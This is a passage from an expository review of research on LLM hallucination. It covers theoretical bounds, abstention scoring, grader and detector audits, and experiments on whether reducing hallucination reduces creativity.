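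The theorem doesn't explain every fabrication. It gives no useful minimum error rate for national capitals, which appear often in training text and which models rarely get wrong. But models often invent references to published papers, such as the honeybee study among the five test answers, even though authors repeat real references on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, which should make errors fairly rare. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may be poorly suited to the task, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

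### Conjecture, fiction and anything new

Kalai and colleagues deliberately don't classify borderline cases. Their theorem holds for any division of plausible texts into V and E, as long as the training text contains nothing from E. One researcher could put the hypothesis about the swifts in V because it is a reasonable conjecture, and another could put it in E because nobody has verified it. The inequality would hold for both, so it can't show which of them is right. The same is true of the story about the seal. The OpenAI preprint exempts fiction only in passing, in a remark that a model should not state falsehoods confidently unless a user asks for something like a story.

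A related result seems at first to settle the matter against new statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, say that a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. They use an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, in which a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training text can produce, and everything else is a hallucination. Let U be the set of statements missing from the training data and K the largest possible number of facts. If a model innovates, then:

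probability that it also hallucinates ≥ 1 − K/|U|

If at most 1,000 of a million unseen statements are facts, at least 99.9 per cent of those statements are false. Within this framework, a model can rule out hallucination only by never producing anything new.

That conclusion depends heavily on the "regular facts" assumption that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for statements that follow from others. For example, the earlier inference that a moth can feed only on the island where its one food plant grows is far more likely to be true than a random sentence about moths. Under the assumption, the two are equally likely, which excludes reasoning from the start. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that the framework has no notion of truth based on meaning. They discuss a relaxed assumption that lets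 the probabilities differ by a limited factor and weakens the bound accordingly.

Das and Srivastava also tested the link between novelty and hallucination in a case that breaks the assumption. They trained very simple models, which choose each word from the few words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. Human judges and four language models then decided whether each new output could pass as a review. The share of outputs that failed closely followed the share that were new. But these models often produce garbled text, and "not a review" is different from "false", so this is weak evidence about modern chatbots. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the link holds for modern chatbots, and suggest that feedback on meaning could reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

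### When a rare answer is worth giving

Later training can teach a model to abstain instead of guessing, but most tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, gave a little. Under the scoring used by those nine, a guess can only help, however unlikely it is to be right.

One proposal, called an open rubric, is to give 1 point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for an error, and to state the value of t in the question. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns t, so the model should answer only if p is greater than t.

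Suppose a model has an unusual answer that is correct, but gives it only a 0.4 probability of being right. At a threshold of t = 0.25, answering scores 0.4 on average and abstaining scores 0.25, so the model should give the answer. At t = 0.5, abstaining scores more, so the model should withhold it. If the model has 100 answers with this probability and its estimate is accurate, the higher threshold prevents 60 errors but also suppresses 40 correct answers.

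This rule penalises low confidence, so an unusual answer is at a disadvantage only if the model gives it too low a probability or the grader is likely to reject it. The grader matters because p is the probability that it will mark the answer correct, rather than the probability that the answer is correct. If the grader would reject half the correct answers of this kind because they are missing from its reference, p falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the model should withhold the answer even at t = 0.25.

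The rule also has no category for a hedged answer. "One possibility is the new slate roof" is neither an abstention nor a plain assertion, but a grader would have to count it as one of the three outcomes. Kalai and colleagues call their three categories deliberately simple and would like evaluations to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

An instruction about scoring can change how often a model answers, as a comparison of two OpenAI models shows. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini almost never abstained, and answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. When the researchers told both models that errors would not be penalised, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8 per cent, above o4-mini's 20.2 per cent. Abstaining had therefore withheld some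 of GPT-5-mini's correct answers, but not many, since the 5.8-point gain in accuracy came with a 55.9-point rise in errors.

### Requiring two answers to agree

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. A model answers the same question twice, gives the first answer if it judges the two consistent, and otherwise abstains. The researchers ran this on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four leading models of the time. The table shows the percentage of questions in each category when the questions didn't mention scoring. Each error figure is the published accuracy minus the published score with a one-point penalty for errors, so it may be off by a point because of rounding.

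| Model | Correct, single answer | Correct, agreement required | Errors, single answer | Errors, agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The method removed more errors than correct answers for every model, but the ratio varied. GPT-5 lost about one correct answer for every four errors it avoided, and Gemini 3 Pro lost about one for every two. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method for all four models.

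With an open rubric, the method helped every model. When the question stated that abstaining earned half a point, which is equivalent to a one-point penalty for errors, the method raised the penalty-based score from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5, from 0.22 to 0.26 for Grok 4 and from 0.14 to 0.17 for Claude Opus 4.5. When errors carried no penalty, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose by one or two points. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

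The experiment doesn't show whether the lost correct answers were unusual ones, but a calculation shows why they might be. Suppose a model gives a rare correct answer on 40 per cent of attempts and a popular misconception on the other 60 per cent. Two independent attempts will both be correct 16 per cent of the time and both repeat the misconception 36 per cent of the time. Requiring them to agree therefore cuts the correct answer from 40 to 16 per cent, a proportionally larger drop than the misconception's fall from 60 to 36 per cent. If the wrong answers were all different, the method would remove every error. Agreement, which some hallucination detectors also use, therefore works badly against a mistake the model often repeats, though it works well against scattered guesses.

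### Avoiding every error while covering every truth

The results so far concern how often a model makes errors. Another line of theory concerns whether a model could make no errors and still be able to produce every valid output.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, model language generation as a game. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, representing everything that would be valid to say. An opponent secretly picks a language from a known, possibly infinite list and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that each eventually appears. After each example, the generator must produce a string the opponent hasn't shown yet. It can check whether a string belongs to any given language on the list, but it never learns which language the opponent picked or whether its own outputs were valid. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs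 are valid.

They proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every such list. This is surprising because Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that, for many lists, no algorithm can reliably work out which language the opponent picked. The new algorithm finds candidate languages that fit the examples so far and are nested inside one another, then generates from the innermost one it has considered. Eventually the true language is one of these candidates, so anything generated from a language nested inside it also belongs to the true language. But the algorithm may keep moving inwards and generate from an ever thinner part of the true language.

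A simplified version of one of their lists shows why this is hard to avoid. The strings are whole numbers, and the opponent's language is either all whole numbers, including negative ones, or all whole numbers from some starting point upwards, where the starting point is 0 or any negative whole number. A cautious generator can always add 1 to the largest example so far. The result is valid whichever language the opponent picked, but this generator never produces a number lower than all the examples.

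Now suppose a stronger generator eventually covers exactly the valid numbers, whichever language the opponent picked. The opponent shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the generator covers exactly the numbers from 0 upwards, which it must eventually do because that could be the true language. The opponent then shows −1 and carries on upwards until the generator covers exactly the numbers from −1 upwards, then shows −2, and so on forever. Every whole number eventually appears, so the true language is all whole numbers, but the generator repeatedly excludes every number below the lowest example so far. It never settles on covering all whole numbers, so no such generator can exist.

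Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved a general version in which the examples are drawn at random instead of chosen by an opponent. They call a generator consistent if the probability that it can output anything invalid or already seen falls to zero as the examples accumulate. It has breadth if the probability that it can output every unseen valid string rises to one. If Gold's problem has no solution for a given list, no generator in a broad class can have both properties. The class includes any program that writes one piece of text at a time, as language models do. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, independently found a list for which consistency conflicts with even a weaker form of breadth.

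The proofs make strong assumptions: every string is clearly valid or invalid, the generator sees only valid examples, and the list of candidates is infinite. With a finite list, Gold's problem always has a solution and the conflict disappears. The standard for breadth is also extreme, since missing a single string counts as failure. But it is lenient about frequency, since a model that would produce a rare truth once in a billion attempts still counts as covering it.

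Later work measures breadth by degree and gets more encouraging results. It lists the valid strings in a fixed order and measures what share of them the generator ever produces, counting further and further along the list. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), this share can fall to zero for the original algorithm, but a better algorithm can always keep it at a half or more in the long run without giving up eventual validity. No algorithm can guarantee more than a half. The conflict between validity and breadth returns for "local" breadth, which measures coverage within particular stretches of the list, so a generator can have a good overall share while missing whole regions of valid output.

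Allowing a model to make more errors doesn't necessarily help it reach more rare truths either. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a list for which the generator covers a vanishing share of the valid strings, however much it is allowed to hallucinate.

### What negative examples change

The conflict disappears if the generator also receives invalid strings, correctly labelled as invalid. Gold had already shown that labelled examples of both kinds are enough to identify the true language on any such list. The generator goes through the list in order and uses the first language that fits every label so far. In the toy game, "all whole numbers" can go first. If that is the true language, no label ever contradicts it and the generator covers everything. If the true language starts at −3, the generator will eventually receive −4 labelled invalid and −3 labelled valid,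 which together give the exact boundary.

Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback, which can show a model what not to say. Real feedback could therefore reduce hallucination without narrowing the range of a model's answers, but whether trained models keep that diversity is an empirical question.

The proof requires the labels to be correct. Suppose the true language is all integers, and a grader labels −5 invalid because it has never seen a number that low. Every remaining candidate language starts at −4 or higher, so the generator stops producing −5 or anything lower. A later example of −6 labelled valid would expose the mistake, because no candidate language would fit both labels. But a grader that rejected −5 for being unfamiliar would probably reject −6 as well.

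## Audits of graders that label true answers as hallucinations

Automatic graders sometimes reject acceptable answers, and Valjakka and colleagues counted how often. They had three small open-weight models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) answer the same 300 questions, which gave 900 answers. The questions came in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA (ordinary trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA.

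One human annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second labelled 300 of them, agreeing with the first on 271. The first annotator judged 499 answers acceptable and 401 to contain a hallucination.

Seven model judges then labelled the same answers. Each judge saw the question, the reference, the answer and a prompt with written instructions. The faithfulness-style prompt ruled out outside knowledge and defined a hallucination as any claim "not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer", which is the condition R ⊭ c. The factual-correctness prompt counted a claim as a hallucination only if the reference contradicts it, the answer contradicts itself, or a specific detail is false. Under this prompt, absence from the reference did not count as contradiction.

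### What one instruction changed

Changing the prompt had the largest effect when GPT-5.4 judged Mistral's answers, of which 147 were acceptable and 153 were not. With the faithfulness-style prompt, GPT-5.4 caught all 153 hallucinations but also flagged 144 of the 147 acceptable answers. Its labels matched the annotator's on 156 of the 300 answers, compared with 153 if it had flagged every answer. With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 40 answers and missed 17 hallucinations, and its kappa with the annotator rose from 0.021 to 0.619. The two human annotators had reached 0.808 on the answers they both labeled.

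In most of the 144 cases, the judge, GPT-5.4, was following its instructions, which were to flag any unsupported claim, and a reference of a few words supports very little. The labels are wrong only if someone reads them as a measure of factual correctness.

The table pools the published counts for all three answering models. False alarms are shown as a percentage of the 499 acceptable answers, and misses as a percentage of the 401 hallucinated ones. Some of the answers that Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B judged were their own.

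| Judge | False alarms, faithfulness prompt | False alarms, factual prompt | Misses, faithfulness prompt | Misses, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76 | 15 | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| GPT-5-nano | 34 | 13 | 12 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 19 | 12 | 30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 | 10 | 15 | 34 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43 | 5 | 27 | 65 |

Unlike GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted most true additions even with the faithfulness-style prompt, so changing the prompt made little difference. A developer who replaced GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge could therefore see the reported hallucination rate fall sharply without any change in the answers. Valjakka and colleagues did not find out why the two models applied the same wording so differently.

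The factual-correctness prompt reduced false alarms for every judge, but it also increased misses. The trade-off was very favourable for GPT-5.4, which had 305 fewer false alarms and 43 more misses. Claude had 30 fewer false alarms and 15 more misses. The trade-off was poor for Llama-3-8B, which had 190 fewer false alarms and 152 more misses. Llama could apply the rule in easy cases, since all seven judges had passed a test of six simple ones, including a correct answer with a true extra detail.

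The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have helped regardless of how it defined hallucination. To check this, Valjakka and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a short and a long version of each prompt. The faithfulness-style prompts produced false alarms on 53 per cent of acceptable answers in the short version and 64 per cent in the long one. For the factual-correctness prompts, the figures were 12 and 11 per cent. The lower rates therefore came from the definition of hallucination, which a short prompt was enough to convey.

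### Removing the extra details

If true additions cause the false alarms, removing the additions should make the false alarms disappear. Valjakka and colleagues tested this on the 140 answers that both annotators had accepted. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut each answer down to the part that answered the question. It could delete words but not add or change any. People who had not seen the judge's labels checked the shortened answers and rejected two, which left 138 pairs of original and shortened answers. The average answer shrank from 48.4 words to 15.6.

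GPT-5-mini then judged both versions with the faithfulness-style prompt. It flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9 per cent) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2 per cent). The deletion cleared 45 answers and caused 4 new false alarms. In one cleared case, the question was which city the River Yarra flows through and the reference was "Melbourne". The full answer added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria.

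This is good evidence that additions cause many of the false alarms, though not all, since 28 answers failed in both versions. It is weaker evidence about unusual answers. The capital of Victoria is not an unusual detail, and the judge flagged the answer because a one-word reference didn't include that detail. The judge would presumably flag obscure true details just as often under the same prompt.

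An obscure true detail might also do worse than a familiar one under the factual-correctness prompt. The judge received no sources beyond the reference, so it had to rely on its own knowledge to decide whether an added detail was true. Valjakka and colleagues did not sort the additions by how well known they were, so their results can't show whether obscure ones did worse.

The human labels aren't perfect either. The results depend on the main annotator's labels, and nobody recorded how often the annotators looked beyond the reference. One accepted answer says that Greek and Roman sculptors used a technique called "flesh-toning", which is at least questionable, so a few of the hallucination flags counted as false alarms may have been correct.

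The study covers only English questions with short references, and the answering models are far weaker than current chatbots. A length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers. Graders become less reliable as answers get longer. With the factual-correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4 to 5 per cent of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and on 18 to 19 per cent of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Long chatbot answers may therefore be harder to grade than these results suggest.

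### Scores that compare wording

Older graders don't need instructions because they compare the answer with the reference by a formula. In the same audit, a strict entailment model flagged 468 of the 499 acceptable answers (94 per cent) as hallucinations and missed only 6 actual hallucinations. The whole answer had to follow from the reference, so if the reference was "Canberra", an answer that added a detail about 1927 could fail. A plain full-sentence answer could fail too, because without the question, the word "Canberra" doesn't imply that Canberra is a capital.

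ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score, had the opposite fault. It missed 195 of the 401 hallucinations (49 per cent) and wrongly flagged 63 acceptable answers (13 per cent), even though Valjakka and colleagues chose its cut-offs to agree as well as possible with the human labels. Those cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3 or 0.5. BERTScore missed 31 per cent of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the acceptable answers.

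At the usual cut-off of 0.3, ROUGE-L rejects far too many correct answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared it with human labels on 200 of Mistral's answers to real Google queries. ROUGE-L flagged 95.7 per cent of the answers that people had judged wrong, but only 40.1 per cent of the answers it flagged were wrong. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, flagged the same share of the wrong answers, and 73.6 per cent of its flags were right. These aren't typical error rates, because the sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two graders disagreed. The paper also found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were true.

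The two studies agree once we account for the cut-off. A high cut-off rejects long true answers, and a low one accepts false answers that share a word with the reference. No cut-off can fix this, because shared words don't measure truth. If the reference for the question about bats is "Bats are not blind", the false answer "Bats are blind" scores 0.86, because it contains three of the reference's four words in order and nothing else. The true test answer, "No. Bats can see, and many fruit bats find food mainly by sight and smell", shares only the word "bats" and scores 0.11, so a cut-off of 0.3 would reject it while accepting the false answer.

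Faulty labels can also make a weak detector look good. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer is under the model that generated it, and researchers use it to detect hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* evaluated this detector by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For Mistral's answers to the Google queries, perplexity's AUROC was 0.852 when the labels came from ROUGE-L and 0.584 when they came from the model judge.

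### String matching

A simpler method is to search the answer for the reference. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues used this method in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) to label answers for training and testing a detector. They converted both texts to lower case, then labeled the answer factual if it contained the reference word for word and a hallucination if it didn't.

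This rule is very lenient towards additions. "Canberra, which replaced Melbourne as the seat of the federal parliament in 1927" passes because it contains "Canberra", and it would still pass if the date were wrong. "Sydney, not Canberra" passes too.

String matching can reject correct paraphrases. If the reference is "1 October 1998", the answer "October 1, 1998" fails because the characters are in a different order. A list of accepted alternatives helps, and TriviaQA has one, but the HotpotQA questions in this study had only one reference string each.

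A refusal normally fails the rule because it doesn't contain the reference, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination even though it asserts nothing false. But if the reference is "no", the refusal counts as factual because "know" contains those letters.

Goldshtein and colleagues acknowledge that short references can match unrelated words and that the rule can penalise appropriate abstention. Their open-weight models had to keep generating up to 100 tokens after finishing an answer, and a match in that extra text was enough to pass. A detector trained on such labels learns to predict the result of a text search, so it may learn to flag refusals and paraphrases as well as errors.

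Studies also treat refusals differently. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations, while Valjakka and colleagues accept "I am not sure" because it makes no false claim.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Some detectors work without a reference by asking the model the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the best-known version. The model gives ten answers, and a program groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. The program then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

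H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In the simplified version of the method, pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The full version also uses the probabilities the model gave to its words. A high H means the answers disagree. The examples below use base-2 logarithms, which give H in bits. Another base would rescale all the results equally.

- If seven answers say one thing and three say another, H = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits.
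- If all ten repeat the same misconception, there is one group with a share of 1, and H = 0.
- If a user asks for the opening of a story and gets ten different ones, each has a share of 0.1, and H = log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, the highest possible value for ten answers.

Entropy gives the unanimous misconception the best possible score and the ten stories the worst. In the seven-to-three case, the score is the same whether the majority or the minority answer is true. Filtering on entropy therefore has the same weakness as requiring two responses to agree.

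Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. They did not intend the method for stories, and they explicitly exclude consistent errors learned from training data, including common misconceptions. They also warn that the method does not guarantee factual answers. They suggest using it to decline risky questions, warn users or prompt a search for more information.

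Semantic entropy worked fairly well for that purpose. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and mathematics, where answers should normally agree, but the grouping could still go wrong. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The program put the year and the full date in different groups and flagged a correct answer.

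Later tests were less favorable to semantic entropy. *The Illusion of Progress* compared it with the average length of a model's repeated answers, using labels from a model judge and prompts with a few worked examples. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.773 for a Llama model and 0.732 for Mistral, while average length alone reached 0.721 and 0.713. Agreement between answers therefore carries information about errors, but not much more than answer length does.

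Others who recommend the method don't always repeat the original warnings. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes answers that agree as "more trustworthy" and the method as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". Agreement does make an error less likely on average, but if a model had learned an outdated dose and repeated it ten times, the dose would pass the gate. The research target has changed little. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes confabulations as answers that are arbitrary or inconsistent across repeated attempts.

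Other detectors examine a model's internal activity instead of its repeated answers, but they can pick up shortcuts too. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested a leading detector called ReDeEP on a collection of document-based tasks. Annotators had found hallucinations in 86 per cent of one model's attempts to write text from structured data, compared with 52 per cent of its answers to questions and 46 per cent of its summaries.

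Dubanowska and colleagues then tried a rule that flagged every output from the structured-data task and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.712, close to the 0.733 and 0.746 of the two versions of ReDeEP, even though the rule did not depend on whether any statement was true. Detectors trained on one collection also performed little better than chance on another. Nobody checked whether they flagged unusual answers more often, but a detector that has learned to recognise a type of task could reject a good answer because of what the user asked for.

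### When the familiar answer is false

TruthfulQA's questions invite familiar falsehoods, so a grader that rewarded agreement or popularity would favour "seven years of bad luck" over "broken glass" as the result of breaking a mirror. A grader with a reference answer can mark the less familiar true answer as correct, but only if the reference is right and the grader interprets it correctly.

Bang and colleagues found incorrect answers in the answer key, and some other entries are hard to apply. For the question of what colour Greek and Roman statues originally were, the key accepts both "vibrant hues" and "natural hues", which suggest different colours. Another question asks whether "you" own a gun only for self-defence. The reference answer is that the speaker is an artificial intelligence and owns nothing, so a gun owner who truthfully answered yes would contradict it.

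The two annotators in Valjakka's audit also agreed less on TruthfulQA (kappa 0.690) than on TriviaQA (0.796) or HotpotQA (0.832), though the samples were too small to be sure of the order. Even with the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5-mini agreed less with the main annotator on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA. The length limit may have contributed to the disagreement along with the questions, because it cut off 192 of the 297 TruthfulQA answers.

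References that decline to answer cause a further problem. Valjakka and colleagues tried an extended factual-correctness prompt that counts any confident, specific claim as a hallucination when the reference is something like "Unknown" or "I have no comment". This rule makes sense for questions nobody can answer, but if someone has found the answer since the reference was written, the judge would have to reject it however good the evidence was. Judgments made with the extended prompt didn't match human judgments consistently better than those made with the simpler one, so there is little reason to accept that risk.

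### True additions and new ideas

None of these audits measures how graders treat creative ideas. The questions had known answers, and the graders wrongly flagged mostly background facts, caveats and explanations. GPT-5.4's false-alarm rate of 76 per cent therefore doesn't measure how often it would reject hypotheses or stories.

The wording of the prompts suggests that a judge would flag the hypothesis about the swifts under the faithfulness-style prompt but pass it under the factual-correctness prompt, which allows vague or non-committal answers unless they contradict the reference or contain a specific false detail. Only running the experiment would show whether real judges follow the prompts in such cases.

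Statistical detectors also face a theoretical objection when used on new explanations. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* (2026) argues that detectors based on entropy or surprise rely on the assumption that hallucinated content deviates from the training data or the supplied context. A new explanation may deviate in the same way, and a bad explanation may be predictable. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how often a detector would reject a good explanation.

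### When strict grading is right

Valjakka and colleagues object only to using faithfulness as a measure of factual correctness. For summaries and answers based on documents, the grader is meant to count unsupported additions as faults, even true ones.

Unsupported statements can also do more damage when other software uses them. Belikova and Rykov point out that an unfaithful output may pass to another tool, enter a system's memory or become input for a second model. If a model summarised a warranty and added a true statement about consumer law, that statement could end up in a database of warranty terms, where nothing would distinguish it from what the manufacturer wrote.

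Strict grading also has a practical advantage, because the judge needs only the document, not reliable knowledge of the world. GPT-5.4 missed 4 of the 401 hallucinations with the faithfulness-style prompt, compared with 47 with the factual-correctness prompt. A publisher who had a person check every flagged sentence might reasonably accept many false alarms in exchange for fewer missed hallucinations. But a model trained on the same labels without such a check could learn to leave out true details along with false ones.

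## Experiments on whether reducing hallucination reduces creativity

Suppressing hallucination could remove true details from a model's answers. A model that never makes up facts might also lose the ability to make up anything else. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, raised this possibility at a Salesforce conference in September 2023. Tech Monitor reports his view that much of the systems' value "relates to the fact they do hallucinate". He said people could already look things up in a database, and a system that never said anything it wasn't completely sure of would "lose the magic". But in the transcript of the conversation, *The Future of Trusted AI with Marc Benioff and Sam Altman*, he also wants models not to hallucinate "when you don't want them to hallucinate".

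*A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) cites Altman and adds two cases from the history of science. People once dismissed Copernicus's view that the Earth goes round the Sun as a factual error, and Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin through an accident. But neither case involves a useful falsehood. Copernicus contradicted the accepted reference and was right, like the test answer that bats can see. Fleming's accident was a real event, which he then investigated.

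In *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, Oliver Bown objects that people can imagine freely without mistaking what they imagine for fact. He describes creativity as a search that involves producing candidates and evaluating them. A language model is good at producing candidates, but the user must make the final evaluation. Bown's example of poor evaluation is a supermarket's recipe app, which recommended an original drink that would have given off chlorine gas.

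Altman and Bown could both be partly right. The same internal processes might produce both inventions and errors, but a model or its user might still be able to reject only the errors.

### Switching off parts of a model

*Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (Glazer, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for shared processes. The study used two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. These models pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other words, and a feed-forward block, which processes each word's representation separately. The heads and the block add their outputs to a running representation of the text.

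Glazer and colleagues treated each attention head and each quarter of a feed-forward block as a separate part. They switched off one part at a time by replacing its output with its average output over a body of reference text. The part then contributes the same thing whatever the input, which disrupts the model less than removing the output.

To find the parts of each model that matter for creativity, Glazer and colleagues measured how far each replacement lowered the model's scores on two story-writing tests. In the first, the model writes up to five sentences that include three given words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", while avoiding the obvious plot. In the second, called CS4, it revises a story to satisfy between 7 and 39 constraints, and GPT-4 judges the result. They ranked the parts on each test, averaged the two ranks and kept the top ten for each model.

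They then switched off each of those ten parts while the model answered factual questions, 2,000 from TriviaQA and 2,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. For comparison, they did the same with 200 randomly chosen parts. Several of the top ten raised accuracy on both question sets by much more than the random parts did. The models' general ability to predict text hardly changed, and their answers were about as long as before, so the gains did not come from damaging the models or shortening their answers.

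This is good evidence that some parts contribute to both inventive stories and wrong answers. It is less clear how many do, because Glazer and colleagues show results only for the parts in the top ten that beat the random control. Their examples of corrected answers come from four parts in Llama and five in Qwen, so about half of the top ten may have had no clear effect or a harmful one. The control is also rather easy to beat, because many randomly chosen parts probably matter little for any task, while the top ten all had a large effect on at least one. A stricter comparison would use parts that matter just as much for a task unrelated to creativity.

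The two measurements also have problems. The first story test scores "surprise", the average distance in meaning between neighbouring sentences. Glazer and colleagues cite earlier work in which this score agreed well with expert judgments of creativity, but a story that jumped between unrelated topics could also score well. GPT-4's ratings on the second test provide a partial check.

The factual tests count any answer that doesn't match the reference as a hallucination. Some of these answers are wrong, as when Qwen said the 2006 football World Cup was held in Italy, which won it, instead of Germany. Others are true. Asked what hobble, pencil and dirndl are types of, Qwen answered "clothing", but the reference was "skirt". Asked for the decade in which the New Model Army was created, it answered "1645" instead of "1640s". For both of these questions, switching off a part of the model linked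 to creativity produced the expected wording, and the change counted as a gain in factual accuracy.

### Steering towards and away from creativity

Glazer and colleagues also changed the models' behaviour without switching anything off. For each of 50 sets of three words, they separately asked each model for an unconventional story and a straightforward one. They averaged the model's internal activity while it wrote each kind, then subtracted the straightforward average from the unconventional one. The resulting list of numbers represents a direction, roughly "more creative". Steering means adding a multiple of that list to the model's internal activity at every word it writes. A negative multiple pushes the model in the opposite direction.

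The table shows some of the results. Accuracy is the percentage of TriviaQA questions answered correctly, and surprise is the score from the first story test.

| Steering strength | Llama accuracy | Llama surprise | Qwen accuracy | Qwen surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2 | 0.039 | 50.0 | 0.058 |
| −1.5 | 50.2 | 0.036 | 48.0 | 0.062 |
| 0 (no steering) | 50.2 | 0.051 | 45.0 | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2 | 0.053 | 37.5 | 0.078 |
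| +2 | 44.0 | 0.057 | 33.8 | 0.083 |

From the lowest strength to the highest, accuracy falls and surprise rises in both models, as expected if there is a trade-off. But the change in accuracy for a given change in surprise varies a great deal. At a strength of −1.5, Llama's stories became much less surprising, but its accuracy didn't improve. At +1, Qwen lost 7.5 points of accuracy and its stories became no more surprising. Pushing a model towards creativity can therefore make it less accurate without making it more creative, even by this test.

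Steering away from creativity also lowered both models' scores on two standard tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. In one test, the model lists unusual uses for everyday objects, and in the other, it lists words with unrelated meanings. Steering towards creativity raised three of the four scores and left the fourth almost unchanged.

Finally, Glazer and colleagues built a "hallucination" direction from each model's right and wrong answers to 500 trivia questions and compared it with the creativity direction. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The similarity was 0.74 for Qwen and 0.69 for Llama. The two directions strongly resemble each other, but they are still about 45 degrees apart, so each contains a good deal that the other lacks.

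The control was a direction for positive and negative sentiment, taken from film reviews. In Llama it was nearly unrelated to the creativity and hallucination directions, but in Qwen its similarity to them was −0.46 and −0.39, respectively. This shows that directions for apparently unrelated things can be far from independent, which makes Qwen's 0.74 a little less striking. The hallucination direction may also partly represent uncertainty or difficulty, since models tend to get hard questions wrong.

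### Three ways of reducing hallucination

Developers who want fewer hallucinations don't usually switch off attention heads. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested three methods designed for that purpose:

- Chain of Verification makes the model draft an answer, write questions that would check the draft, answer them, and then produce a final version.
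- DoLa changes how the model picks each word. It takes the scores that the last layer gives to possible next words and subtracts the scores from an earlier layer. This favours words that gained support as the text passed through the model, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges late.
- Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the request. Banerjee and colleagues added three passages each time.

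They tried the methods on up to five models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). One test, NeoCoder, consists of 199 programming problems with a growing list of forbidden techniques. They used the other test, CS4, without retrieval because there is no obvious collection of documents to search when writing a story.

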